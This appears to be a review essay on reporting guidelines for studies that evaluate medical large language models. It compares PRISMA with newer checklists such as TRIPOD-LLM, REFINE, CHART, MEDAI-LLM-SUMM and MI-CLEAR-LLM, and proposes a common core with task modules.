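# Reporting standards for evaluations of biomedical language models

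## What a reporting guideline does and why PRISMA is the model

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have published many tests of LLMs on medical work, including licensing exams, patients' questions and hospital paperwork. A reporting standard for these tests lists what the published account must state, such as which model the researchers ran and who marked its answers. Other kinds of medical research have had such lists since the 1990s. The one for systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the studies on a question, is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses).

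In *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at the US National Library of Medicine, surveyed a literature that had doubled every month for half a year. They found that studies in which experts mark a model's free-text answers had no agreed evaluation axes, the qualities on which raters judge an output, such as accuracy, completeness or safety. The studies also had no agreed scoring guidelines, the instructions for turning those judgements into numbers, so nobody could directly compare their results. The group proposed a "reporting consensus, such as the PRISMA statement". This is a sensible proposal, but it addresses less of the problem than it seems to.

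### How researchers test a medical LLM

The simplest way to evaluate a model is to give it an exam. MedQA is a widely used benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Its multiple-choice questions follow the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. In 2023 Tian and colleagues listed 60.2% for GPT-3.5 and 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and a human expert score of 87.0%. All models are marked against the same key, but their preparation can differ. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 further on a mixture of medical question sets that included MedQA, while GPT-4, which scored 86.1%, only had a few worked examples in its prompt. Clinicians also don't get a list of four possible answers for each patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney,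 Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes exam scores as an early signal of performance that reflects factual recall more than usefulness in practice.

Expert rating is closer to real use. For Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2, a panel of clinicians rated the model's written answers to medical questions on several axes, including agreement with scientific consensus, appropriateness of content and extent of possible harm. The panel rated answers to only 140 questions, probably because of the cost of expert time, according to Tian and colleagues.

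Automated scoring avoids that cost. Researchers have scored summaries of radiology reports with ROUGE, for example, a metric that counts the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. ROUGE can give a wrong output a high score, since "The scan shows no fracture" and "The scan shows a fracture" share four of their five words but have opposite meanings. It can also give a correct answer a low score if the wording differs from the reference. A newer option is the LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs of the model under test, usually against written criteria.

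Finally, researchers can study a model in clinical use. In one deployment that McKinney and colleagues describe, physicians reviewed AI-generated discharge summaries (accounts of a hospital stay that patients take home) and used a structured form to record the type of each error and the likelihood and potential severity of harm. Studies of clinical use also include randomised trials, such as those that compare physicians with and without an LLM.

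Tian and colleagues directed their complaint at expert rating, where it applies most strongly. An exam comes with a defined dimension to measure and a scoring rule, but a panel of clinicians rating free-text answers has neither until somebody writes them, and each team has tended to write its own.

### Reporting, conduct and appraisal

The standard definition comes from the EQUATOR Network, an academic group that works to improve the reporting of health research. Its *What is a reporting guideline?* defines a reporting guideline as "a checklist, flow diagram, or structured text" that guides authors in reporting a specific type of research and was developed using an explicit method. The guideline lists the minimum information that a reader needs to understand the study, a researcher to replicate it, a doctor to act on it, or a reviewer to include it in a systematic review. The statistician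 Douglas Altman gave the reason for having one: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done" (quoted in Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*).

A reporting guideline is easily confused with a protocol, a conduct standard or a quality-appraisal tool. In an LLM study, for example, the team might specify in a protocol, written beforehand, that two clinicians will rate every answer. Under a conduct standard, teams in general should use at least two. Readers use a quality-appraisal tool to decide how much a single rater should lower their confidence in the result. Under a reporting guideline, authors state how many raters there were, even if there was only one. A study can therefore be well reported and still be a poor test, as when the paper discloses that one of its authors marked every answer knowing which ones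 came from the model.

Systematic reviewers use PRISMA-P for protocols, the Cochrane Handbook for conducting reviews, and tools such as AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS for appraising their quality. In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) warn against using PRISMA for any of these purposes, but add that it is useful to read when planning a review.

In practice, reporting and conduct overlap. Moher, Liberati and colleagues (2009), in *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, call them distinct concepts but concede that they are closely intertwined in systematic reviews. If a review doesn't report the risk of bias in its studies, a reader may well suspect that nobody assessed it. Researchers also often use reporting checklists to score papers. Logullo and colleagues object that one team will call a paper well reported if it covers 70% of the items,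 while another will require 80%. They argue that a checklist is by definition a minimum, so the only consistent threshold is all of the items. They make an exception for TRIPOD, the guideline for studies of prediction models, because its developers wrote a separate evaluation form that breaks each item into questions an assessor can score.

The distinction matters for AI because there are more tools for reporting a clinical AI study than for judging whether to believe it. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools. Of these, 26 were reporting guides, 16 were for critical appraisal, two assessed study quality and two assessed the risk of bias.

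### What PRISMA contains and where it came from

PRISMA grew out of audits that found poor reporting in published reviews. In 1987 Mulrow examined 50 review articles from four leading medical journals and found that none met all eight of her scientific criteria. The same year, Sacks and colleagues checked 83 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) for 23 characteristics and found that the average paper reported 7.7 of them adequately. In response, an international group developed a guideline in 1996 called QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses). It covered only meta-analyses of randomised trials and was not published until 1999, according to *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, the explanation paper for QUOROM's successor, PRISMA.

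A group of 29 people developed that successor at a three-day meeting in Ottawa in June 2005 and revised the draft checklist 11 times afterwards. It was published in 2009 as PRISMA, renamed because it now covered systematic reviews as well as meta-analyses. Moher and colleagues added items on the review's protocol, bias across studies and funding. They also tightened the requirements for describing the literature search. Authors now had to give the full search strategy for at least one database so that others could repeat it.

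The current version, PRISMA 2020, extends the requirement to report full search strategies to every database, register and website searched. The checklist has 27 items in seven sections that follow the order of a paper, from the title to other information such as funding and competing interests. Most items are specific. Item 8 requires authors to state how many reviewers screened each record, whether they worked independently and what automation tools they used. Item 16 requires them to cite studies that looked eligible but were excluded, and to explain why. Item 24 covers changes to the protocol, and item 27 covers which data and code are public and where to find them.

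The checklist comes with a flow diagram, a separate 12-item checklist for abstracts, and an explanation paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021). The flow diagram tracks the numbers from the first search to the final set of studies. In one review, whose abstract the paper reprints as a good example, 8,122 records were narrowed to 21 eligible studies, and data were available for 15 trials. Abstracts have their own checklist because some readers have access to nothing else. For each item in the main checklist, the explanation paper gives the reason for reporting it, the essential elements, any that are desirable but not essential, and an example from a published review.

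The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) contributed to PRISMA 2020 but did not write it. The network mostly supports the separate groups that write guidelines. Its most important output, according to an article in Science Editor, is its online library of guidelines. It also promotes guidance on how to develop a guideline, and the PRISMA 2020 team adapted that guidance. The team reviewed 60 existing documents on reporting reviews, surveyed methodologists and journal editors (110 of the 220 invited replied), and debated the wording at a two-day meeting in Edinburgh in 2018.

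By August 2020, more than 60,000 reports had cited the 2009 version of PRISMA, and almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed it. This wide use is probably why Tian and colleagues chose it as their example. These figures do not show whether endorsement changes what authors write.

### How far the analogy carries

PRISMA is a guideline for reviews of existing studies, whereas an evaluation of an LLM is a study in its own right, so PRISMA's items about searching databases and screening records have no obvious counterpart in it. A guideline "like PRISMA" for these evaluations can therefore only be the same kind of instrument with different contents, and there are closer models to start from, such as TRIPOD-LLM and the chatbot guideline CHART. Zabaleta and Lin explain in *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) that their own framework and PRISMA-trAIce concern systematic reviews that people carry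 out with AI, while PRISMA-AI concerns reviews about AI in healthcare. None of the three covers evaluations of medical models. The PRISMA name also implies a process for building consensus. In *PRISMA-trAIce* (2026), Moher, Page and colleagues, writing as members of the PRISMA Executive, declined to endorse that checklist because its developers had not gone through the Executive's consensus procedures.

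The bigger problem is that PRISMA does not specify which outcomes reviewers should seek. Item 10a only requires them to list and define every outcome for which they sought data. A reviewer of pain treatments may choose any measure of pain at any time point and satisfy the item by describing the choice and how they made it.

Two teams evaluating LLMs could both follow a perfect checklist and still produce results that cannot be compared. One team might have two physicians grade 140 answers for scientific consensus and possible harm, on three levels, while the other has five nurses grade 200 answers for completeness and empathy, from 1 to 10. A reader would know exactly what each team did but not which model did better. Full reporting would still help, because a third party needs those details to judge whether regrading all the answers on one scale is worth trying. If the axes overlap and both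 teams publish their outputs, regrading could make the results comparable, but only through extra work after the evaluations are finished.

Reporting checklists probably also affect how studies are conducted. A team that knows it will have to describe how it assessed harm is more likely to assess it, which is a good reason to include the item. But the item only encourages teams to measure harm in some way, and they may still use different scales.

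Clinical trials had the same difficulty, which led to a second instrument, the core outcome set. This is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every study in a field should measure and report, though researchers can measure others too. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), the manual of an initiative that promotes such sets, describes how the best-known effort started. European trials in rheumatoid arthritis used different endpoints from North American ones, so their results could not be combined. The people who noticed this helped to found OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), which first met in Maastricht in 1992. Its core set for rheumatoid arthritis includes tender joints, swollen joints, pain and the physician's overall assessment, according to the COMET Initiative's *Core Outcome Set (COS)*.

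Trials that agree on the list of outcomes also need to agree on how to measure them. A survey of 10,000 schizophrenia trials found 2,194 different measurement scales, so two trials can share an outcome and still produce results that cannot be combined. The handbook therefore separates what to measure from how to measure it, and takes from Zarin and colleagues the four parts that a full specification needs. An LLM study could specify the same four parts, as in the examples in the right-hand column.

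| Part of the specification | Example from a trial | Possible counterpart in an LLM study |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Anxiety | Potential for harm |
| How to measure it | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | A four-point harm scale with a written description of each point |
| The figure for each case | Change from baseline at a set time | The worse of two clinicians' ratings of an answer |
| How to combine the figures | Share of participants whose score falls by more than half | Share of answers that both clinicians rate harmless |

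The two complaints of 2023 concern different rows of this table. The lack of shared axes is a gap in the first row, and the lack of scoring guidelines leaves each team to fill in the other three as it chooses. A reporting guideline would make every team disclose its choices for all four rows. Getting teams to make the same choices would require a core outcome set, and then an agreed instrument to go with it.

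It is much less clear whether medicine could agree on a core set for LLMs. The contents depend on who takes part. OMERACT began without patients, and when it took up their perspective in 2002, fatigue emerged as a major outcome, which the group agreed to consider for the core set. A core set also normally covers a single condition, whereas MedHELM, a benchmark suite that McKinney and colleagues describe, sorts clinical work for LLMs into 121 tasks. They point out that criteria from acute care transfer poorly to consumer wellness apps, where there is often no clinician to catch a mistake, and they advise against looking for a single universal metric. If they are right, the field would need several core sets, perhaps one for discharge summaries and another for chatbots that advise patients, sharing only some of their axes.

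## Existing guidelines that could be adapted

Researchers have published at least six reporting checklists for medical LLM studies since 2024, and the consensus that Tian and colleagues called for could build on them. TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE cover almost any such study. CHART is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is for studies of medical text summaries. MI-CLEAR-LLM covers how researchers chose and ran the model. DEAL has one version for teams that develop a model and another for teams that use an existing one.

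### Checklists for LLM studies in general

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for AI prediction models, to models that produce text. It has 19 main items divided into 50 subitems, follows the order of a paper from title to discussion, and comes with a shorter checklist for abstracts.

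Few studies need all 50 subitems. A hospital that trains its own model can describe the training data, for example, but a team that tests ChatGPT can't. TRIPOD-LLM therefore sorts studies by research design and by task. The four designs are building a new model (or substantially retraining one), developing new methods, evaluating an existing model, and evaluating a model as part of clinical work. The nine tasks include classification, long-form question answering, summarisation and outcome forecasting. By the paper's own count, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the other 18 subitems depend on the design or the task. (The printed checklist is slightly shorter, with 49 rows, of which 28 apply to everyone.)

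Suppose a team gives an existing LLM some past hospital records, has it write discharge summaries, and asks clinicians to rate them. The design is "LLM evaluation" and the closest task is "summarization and simplification". This combination removes six of the 49 rows:

- the model's architecture and training (6b)
- how the model turned probabilities into categories (6e)
- instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions (11)
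- the study protocol (14c)
- the study's registration (14d)
- patient and public involvement (15)

Dropping the first three makes sense because the team didn't train the model and isn't sorting anything into categories. It is less clear why a team running an offline evaluation shouldn't have to report whether it had a protocol. Item 17 still requires results on "pre-specified metrics", and without a protocol readers can't check that the team chose its metrics in advance.

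The remaining 43 rows mostly concern the records, the model and the scoring. The team reports the source of the records, the dates of the oldest and newest text, any preprocessing before summarisation, and how it handled missing data. It also reports the model's name, version and last date of training, how the prompts were designed, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the developer hasn't published some of this, the team says so.

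The scoring rows cover the metrics, their relevance to how people will use the summaries and, where applicable, how closely they match human ratings. Because clinicians are judging the text, the team describes their qualifications and demographics, the instructions they received and how much they agreed. In the discussion, the team covers the intended user, the level of human oversight and what should happen when a record is incomplete.

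The filter can leave out relevant rows. If the hospital starts using the model and the team picks only "LLM evaluation in healthcare settings", the rows on protocol, registration and patient involvement come back, as they should. But the row on temperature and other generation settings disappears, even though these settings affect a summary just as much on a ward as in an offline test. Similarly, the row on the quality of generated text applies to five tasks, which don't include conversational agents. Authors who notice these gaps can avoid them by picking more than one category.

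*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) gives all authors the same 44 items, which they answer with yes, partial, no or not applicable. The items fall into six sections: model specification (8 items), prompt design (6), control of randomness (3), dataset integrity (10), output evaluation (10) and implementation (7). Besides the intended user, the implementation section covers any measured clinical benefit, situations in which the model should not be used, monitoring for harmful outputs, privacy and auditing.

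REFINE also covers foundation models that work with images alone or with images and text. Foundation models, such as LLMs, are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Under REFINE, authors report, for example, limits on image size and format and how they aligned and normalised scans. Gallifant and colleagues wrote TRIPOD-LLM for text-only models and advise researchers who work with images to apply it with common sense.

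This strength reflects REFINE's development group, 68% of whom had expertise in radiology AI. Mese and colleagues accept that they may have missed what other specialties need. This probably matters little for the items on models and prompts, which apply to any kind of input. It matters more for clinical use, where the examples include image archives and reading scans before or alongside a radiologist. REFINE also isn't a complete checklist for a paper, because it has no items on funding, competing interests or the choice of sample size. Its developers intend it to complement established guidelines that cover study design.

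Gallifant and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM broadens TRIPOD beyond prediction models, and they name document summarisation as one of its intended uses. If it covered only prediction, it would not apply to the discharge summaries. The EQUATOR Network's library entry gives the scope as studies "developing, tuning, prompt engineering or evaluating" an LLM. Two other papers describe the scope more narrowly. Mese and colleagues place TRIPOD-LLM "within the context of diagnostic and prognostic prediction models", and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard for clinical prediction models, although its own comparison table adds "wide range of tasks".

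TRIPOD-LLM covers more than prediction studies, but its wording can suggest otherwise. The acronym still refers to models for individual prognosis or diagnosis, and item 1 requires every title to specify "the outcome to be predicted", which doesn't fit a study about summaries. Rewording that item would help, since a team that takes the name literally may conclude that the checklist isn't for them.

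### Checklists for chatbots and summaries

Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, present the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which has 12 items with 39 subitems for studies in which researchers ask a chatbot health questions and evaluate its replies. They based the first draft on a review of 137 such studies, so many of the subitems concern problems that can arise when someone types questions into a chat window.

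For example, authors identify both the chatbot and the model behind it, because the surrounding software can change the answers. They give the date of each query, since companies update models without notice, and the city and country, since access and medical advice vary by location. They provide every prompt and response, and state whether each prompt had its own chat session, because earlier messages can influence later replies. They describe any role patients had in writing prompts or rating answers, and say whether the raters knew which chatbot they were judging.

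CHART also has a diagram with spaces for the number of chatbots, prompts, chat sessions, evaluators, valid and missing responses, and repeat queries. It is the closest thing in these checklists to PRISMA's flow diagram, though it is more like a form.

*CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, an appendix to a study in the Journal of the Medical Library Association, shows both parts filled in. The researchers tested five chatbots with four evaluators and recorded 450 responses, all valid. The form makes some weaknesses easy to spot. It gives no version for Copilot and lists zero repeat queries, so readers can't tell whether the same question would have produced the same answer twice. The researchers marked the reference standard item "N/A" because they hadn't used one, and they listed the pages that explain this. That is good reporting, but it also shows that a team can complete CHART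 without a fixed standard for a correct answer.

The same form also shows a gap in CHART. The guideline's explanation paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), mentions temperature only under subitem 4c, which applies to new, tuned or fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, while CHART uses "tuned" for other adjustments, including changes to settings. The library researchers used all five models as they came and marked 4c "N/A". A chatbot has a temperature even if no one has adjusted it, so a team should at least have to report that it used the default or couldn't see the setting.

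MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is narrower still, covering only studies in which an LLM summarises medical text. It has 24 items, four of them optional. Authors start by specifying the clinical task, because that determines what a summary must keep. A summary of a radiology report has to preserve the site and size of each finding, while an oncology discharge summary has to include the tumour's stage and the treatment. Authors then explain how experts produced the reference summaries and resolved disagreements. They also report how they checked for hallucinations, or statements the source doesn't support.

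MEDAI-LLM-SUMM explicitly requires hallucination assessment. Khoruzhaya and colleagues say that no other standard does, though REFINE, which appeared online four days earlier, comes close. It requires authors to report key error metrics and gives the hallucination rate as its first example. Khoruzhaya and colleagues' claim that MEDAI-LLM-SUMM is unusually strict about LLM judges is better supported. Teams that use a judge must report its version, its prompts and its agreement with human raters.

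Some of the checklist's items concern how an evaluation is conducted more than how it is reported. The checklist requires at least two independent experts for each review and expects a power analysis, a calculation of the sample needed to detect a given effect. A team that openly reports using one rater would therefore still fail the first requirement. Both rules are sensible, but including them makes a completed checklist harder to interpret, because a "no" could mean either that the team didn't describe something or that what it described was inadequate.

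### Checklists for how researchers ran the model

MI-CLEAR-LLM is a guideline for studies of how accurately LLMs perform medical tasks. The first version, from 2024, mainly covered commercial chatbots that researchers used through a website. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models accessed through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send queries directly, and to models that researchers run on their own computers. The update has eight categories: model identification, access mode, input data, adaptation, prompt design, prompt execution, management of randomness, and independence of the test data.

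Within their narrow scope, Park and colleagues' guidelines are more specific than the general checklists. They recommend that researchers who run an open model themselves report where they got its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and exactly which release they used. Researchers who ask each question several times should report how they combined the answers, because readers need the rule to interpret the score. A model that gets a question right once in three attempts scores a point if one correct answer is enough, but not under a majority vote. Park and colleagues also recommend stating whether the people who wrote the prompts had seen the test data, since they could have unintentionally fitted the wording to it.

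MI-CLEAR-LLM covers almost nothing that happens after the model answers, and has no items on the reference standard, raters or harm. Park and colleagues limited it deliberately and refer readers to TRIPOD-LLM, DEAL and CHART for what it omits. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues used MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM to examine 246 radiology papers.

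DEAL (Development, Evaluation, and Assessment of Large Language Models), from 2025, has two pathways, which Mese and colleagues describe as one for advanced model development and one for off-the-shelf applications. This is a much simpler filter than TRIPOD-LLM's codes, and it captures the most important division, since a team that didn't build the model often can't answer questions about its training. But it doesn't distinguish between tasks. In the comparison by Khoruzhaya and colleagues, DEAL covers prompts in detail but only mentions hallucinations and LLM judges, and it requires evaluation metrics without detailing them.

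### When the study design needs its own guideline

Some LLM studies are also diagnostic accuracy studies or clinical trials, and these designs have their own guidelines. For example, researchers might run an LLM on past emergency department notes to flag patients who may have a blood clot in the lung, then compare its flags with scan results. This measures diagnostic accuracy, so the study should follow STARD-AI, which adds or modifies 18 items in STARD 2015, the general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies. Readers need to know, for instance, how researchers selected the patients, because a model can look better when the sample contains only obvious cases.

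If a few doctors then try the system on current patients, the relevant guideline is DECIDE-AI, which covers early clinical evaluation of AI decision-support systems. At this stage, how doctors respond to the flags matters as well as how often the flags are right. If a hospital later randomly assigns patients or doctors to work with or without the system, the researchers need CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the 25 in CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials. Researchers testing a model on exam questions need none of the three guidelines.

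These guidelines supplement an LLM checklist rather than replace it. According to Khoruzhaya and colleagues, neither STARD-AI nor CONSORT-AI covers prompts. Mese and colleagues recommend that a randomised trial of an LLM use CONSORT-AI for the trial design and REFINE for the model. Huo and colleagues write that CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. They plan extensions for other designs and encourage authors in the meantime to use CHART together with the relevant guideline, such as CONSORT for trials or STROBE for observational studies. This is slightly confusing, but the sensible reading is that CHART isn't enough by itself for these studies.

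### What each checklist requires

The table compares five of the checklists on 11 kinds of information that readers need to interpret a result. "Requires" means an item, or the published instruction for it, tells authors to report the information where it applies. "Mentions" means the information comes up only as an example, in a narrower case or as part of something else. The numbers in brackets are the checklists' own item numbers.

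| Information | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | REFINE | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | MEDAI-LLM-SUMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Requires (6a) | Requires (3a) | Requires (1.1) | Requires | Requires (B1) |
| Prompts | Requires (9a, 9b) | Requires (5a, 5b) | Requires (2.1–2.3) | Requires | Requires (B5) |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Requires (6c) | Mentions (4c) | Requires (3.1) | Requires | Mentions (B3) |
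| Contamination | Requires (2i, 5c) | Omits | Requires (4.4, 4.10) | Requires | Omits |
| Reference standard | Requires for annotated data (8a–8c) | Requires (7a) | Requires (4.7) | Omits | Requires (C2) |
| Who rated the outputs | Requires (7d) | Requires (7bi) | Requires (5.2) | Omits | Requires (D2, D3) |
| Agreement between raters | Requires (7d) | Mentions (7biii) | Requires (5.2) | Omits | Requires (D3) |
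| LLM judges | Mentions (8c) | Mentions (diagram) | Mentions (5.1) | Omits | Requires (B4, D5) |
| Harms | Mentions (7a) | Requires (10c) | Requires (6.4, 6.5) | Omits | Requires (D4) |
| Results by subgroup | Mentions (19a) | Mentions (10b) | Requires (5.4) | Omits | Mentions (C3) |
| Intended clinical use | Requires (3b, 19d) | Requires (2a, 2b) | Requires (6.1, 6.2) | Omits | Requires (A1, A4) |

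REFINE is the most complete, covering ten of the 11 rows. The exception is LLM judges, for which it only requires authors to say that they used model-based scoring. Adding the two items on judges from MEDAI-LLM-SUMM would fix this. A group that wants to start from a single existing list should probably choose REFINE and add items on sample size, funding and competing interests from elsewhere.

Only model identity and prompts are compulsory in all five guidelines, and even for these the same mark can stand for different requirements. TRIPOD-LLM covers how authors designed their prompts and what data they used, but does not explicitly require the wording. CHART, REFINE and MEDAI-LLM-SUMM all require the prompts themselves, and MI-CLEAR-LLM requires representative prompts that a reader could copy and run. The requirements in the contamination row differ just as much. TRIPOD-LLM requires the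 dates of the training and test texts and, in the abstract, a statement of whether the test data were held out of training. Under REFINE, authors confirm that they used no test data in training, fine-tuning or prompt design. If a commercial model's training data are secret, they can confirm this only for their own work.

CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM largely fill each other's gaps. MI-CLEAR-LLM thoroughly covers how the model produced its answers but does not address how people judged them. CHART covers the judging fairly well but omits contamination. A team that used both would cover everything in the table except LLM judges, subgroups and agreement between raters.

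Tian and colleagues worried most about expert rating in the literature, and the general checklists have more gaps here than the table suggests. TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE require authors to report how far raters agreed, but neither has an item on blinding (whether raters knew which system had written an answer). CHART has an item on blinding but doesn't require a figure for agreement. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM requires both, but only for summaries. Both matter because raters can agree closely and still share a bias towards text they know a doctor wrote.

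The most surprising weakness in TRIPOD-LLM is that no item covers how dangerous errors were. Item 7a covers only their presence and type. A team could follow TRIPOD-LLM completely and still report the omission of a penicillin allergy from a discharge summary as the same type of error as the omission of the ward's phone number.

None of the checklists specifies what to evaluate or how to score it. Gallifant and colleagues write that TRIPOD-LLM "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate LLMs". CHART's explanation paper recommends no particular performance measures, but authors should justify their choice. It also endorses no system for classifying harm, although it gives the World Health Organization's five levels, from no harm to death, as an example. REFINE lists possible methods, from rating scales to ROUGE, and authors pick one and explain why it suits the task. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM,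 authors can combine repeated answers by any method as long as they explain it.

MEDAI-LLM-SUMM comes closest to addressing the 2023 complaint about missing axes and scoring guidelines. It sets a minimum of two experts and calls for a validated questionnaire with defined criteria and scales. But a team can adopt an existing questionnaire or design its own, and the checklist lists clinical qualities, such as preserving drug dosages and the order of events, only as things that the metrics "may include". The complaint therefore still stands, even though several guidelines have answered the call for a reporting guideline.

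### A common core or separate checklists

One way to combine these lists could be to write a common core for every LLM evaluation and add modules for particular tasks and study designs. TRIPOD-LLM already works roughly like this. Mese and colleagues say that future work on REFINE may explore modules for radiology, clinical documentation and decision support while keeping a common core. The alternative is to continue as now, with each group writing its own checklist and authors combining them as needed.

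Khoruzhaya and colleagues defend separate checklists by arguing that a narrow scope allows detailed, practical recommendations. They have a point, because TRIPOD-LLM has only one row specific to summarisation, and that row concerns preprocessing. The guideline has no specific guidance on what makes a good reference summary, which is one of the hardest parts of a summarisation study. A small group working on one task can also publish a checklist without waiting for radiologists, chatbot researchers and statisticians to agree.

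Combining guidelines makes more work for authors. Khoruzhaya and colleagues recommend using their checklist alongside TRIPOD-LLM, which for the discharge summaries means completing 43 rows plus 24 items. Following both CONSORT-AI and REFINE in a randomised trial means addressing 83 items. Many of these items overlap, so authors have to describe their prompts, data and ethical approval more than once, in answer to slightly different questions.

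More seriously, separate groups leave out issues that aren't specific to their task. CHART has no item on contamination, although a chatbot's training data can include its test questions just as easily as any other LLM's can. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM has no clear requirement to report the summariser's temperature, although randomness affects summaries as much as it affects diagnoses. These gaps probably depend on who happened to be in each group, and a shared core of reporting items would close them for everyone.

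The core should therefore contain whatever doesn't depend on the task: the model, the prompts, the settings, contamination, the reference standard, who or what did the scoring, and how far the scorers agreed. Existing items could cover all of this with little rewriting. The modules would hold the rest. A chatbot module would include how chat sessions were handled and what role patients played. A summary module would include how reference summaries were made and how omissions and hallucinations were sought, and an image module would include how scans were processed. Every study should report harms, but the types of harm to look for would also belong in the modules, since a missed allergy and a badly worded reply to an anxious patient need different checks. Study designs need no new items, because the core could refer authors to STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI or CONSORT-AI.

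This would be easier to organise than the number of checklists suggests, because many of the same people wrote them. Five of the seven people who wrote the MI-CLEAR-LLM update also worked on REFINE, and the statistician Gary Collins co-wrote both TRIPOD-LLM and CHART.

The harder design question is who decides which items a study can skip. TRIPOD-LLM sets this in advance through its codes, so a mistake in the codes, like the missing temperature row for hospital studies, affects everyone who relies on them. REFINE lets authors mark any item "not applicable", which is more flexible but makes it easy to avoid awkward questions. A reasonable compromise is to make the core compulsory, use codes only for the modules, and require a reason for every "not applicable", such as the library researchers' explanation that they had no reference standard.

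Modules would also allow a guideline to set different evaluation axes for each type of study. If hospitals and researchers ever agreed on what every study of discharge summaries should measure, they could add the list to the discharge summary module without imposing it on studies of chatbots or scans.

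## Identifying the model and how it was run

A common core would have to begin with the model, because a score means little to readers who don't know which system produced it. In many early papers, researchers wrote only that they had tested ChatGPT, a product in which OpenAI has used many different models since 2022. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) warns more generally that "identical chatbot names may map to different backend models over time".

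### Versions and dates

A model's name can be too vague to identify what was tested. Park and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which has at least three versions, dated May, August and November 2024. A chat window labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of them, and OpenAI could switch versions without notice. Suppose one team found in June 2024 that GPT-4o answered 60% of a set of questions correctly, and another team found in December that it answered 75%. If both reported only "GPT-4o", readers couldn't tell whether the second team had written better prompts or tested a newer version.

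Researchers who use an API can often avoid this by requesting a dated version and reporting its identifier. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (2026) includes a table of identifiers, release dates and knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which the training data end) for the four models tested. The identifier for GPT-5.1 includes its full date, 13 November 2025. The identifier for Gemini 3 Pro, "gemini-3-pro-preview", has no date. The model behind it could change without notice, so readers also need to know when the researchers ran it.

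In a chat app, the query date is usually the best substitute for a version. It narrows the possibilities to the models the provider was running that day, and readers can compare it with any release notes. If the provider later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the study, but readers can still use the version and date to tell which other results are comparable.

Researchers can download an open model and keep an exact copy, so it won't change without their knowledge. The model's name still doesn't identify exactly what they ran, because people often compress open models to fit on smaller computers by storing the weights less precisely. Park and colleagues quote one team that ran Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights and Gemma 2 27B with 8-bit weights because of limited memory. Another team running the uncompressed models could get different answers. Mese and colleagues list compression, tools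 and safety layers among the reasons models with similar names can behave differently.

### Apps, APIs and prompts

How researchers access a model affects what they are testing. A chat app usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The provider often hides these instructions and can change them at any time. Through an API, researchers can write their own system prompt and report it in the paper.

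If a paper doesn't report how researchers accessed the model, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the model or to the product built around it. Park and colleagues consider chat apps generally unsuitable for testing accuracy on standalone questions. That is reasonable for exam questions, but a team studying the advice patients receive should use the app, because patients do. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) tested five chatbots on nutrition questions through their websites and stated that it was comparing products, not the underlying models. A hospital that builds its own software on one of those models may get different results.

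The user's prompt matters just as much. Park and colleagues cite a study in which a model assigned LI-RADS categories, which radiologists use to grade how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer. Changing "Calculate the LI-RADS category" to "Determine the LI-RADS category" substantially changed the outputs. If a paper described its prompt only as "a request for the LI-RADS category", another team trying to repeat the study would have to guess the wording.

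Reporting the full prompt can be easy. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* (2026) put "Please answer the following question:" before each of 25 questions and added nothing else. If a team developed its prompt by trial and error, readers also need to know how many versions it tried. A team that tests 20 wordings and reports the best is likely to get a higher score than a team that writes only one, even with the same model. Park and colleagues encourage authors to report the failed versions too, so that others don't repeat them.

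### Tools and memory

Tools can change a score more than a new version does. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 127 questions about predicting cardiovascular risk. Alone, GPT-4 answered 44% correctly and GPT-4o answered 50%. With access to external tools and sources of information, each model answered all but one question correctly. Reporting that GPT-4 scored 99%, without mentioning the tools, would more than double the model's apparent ability.

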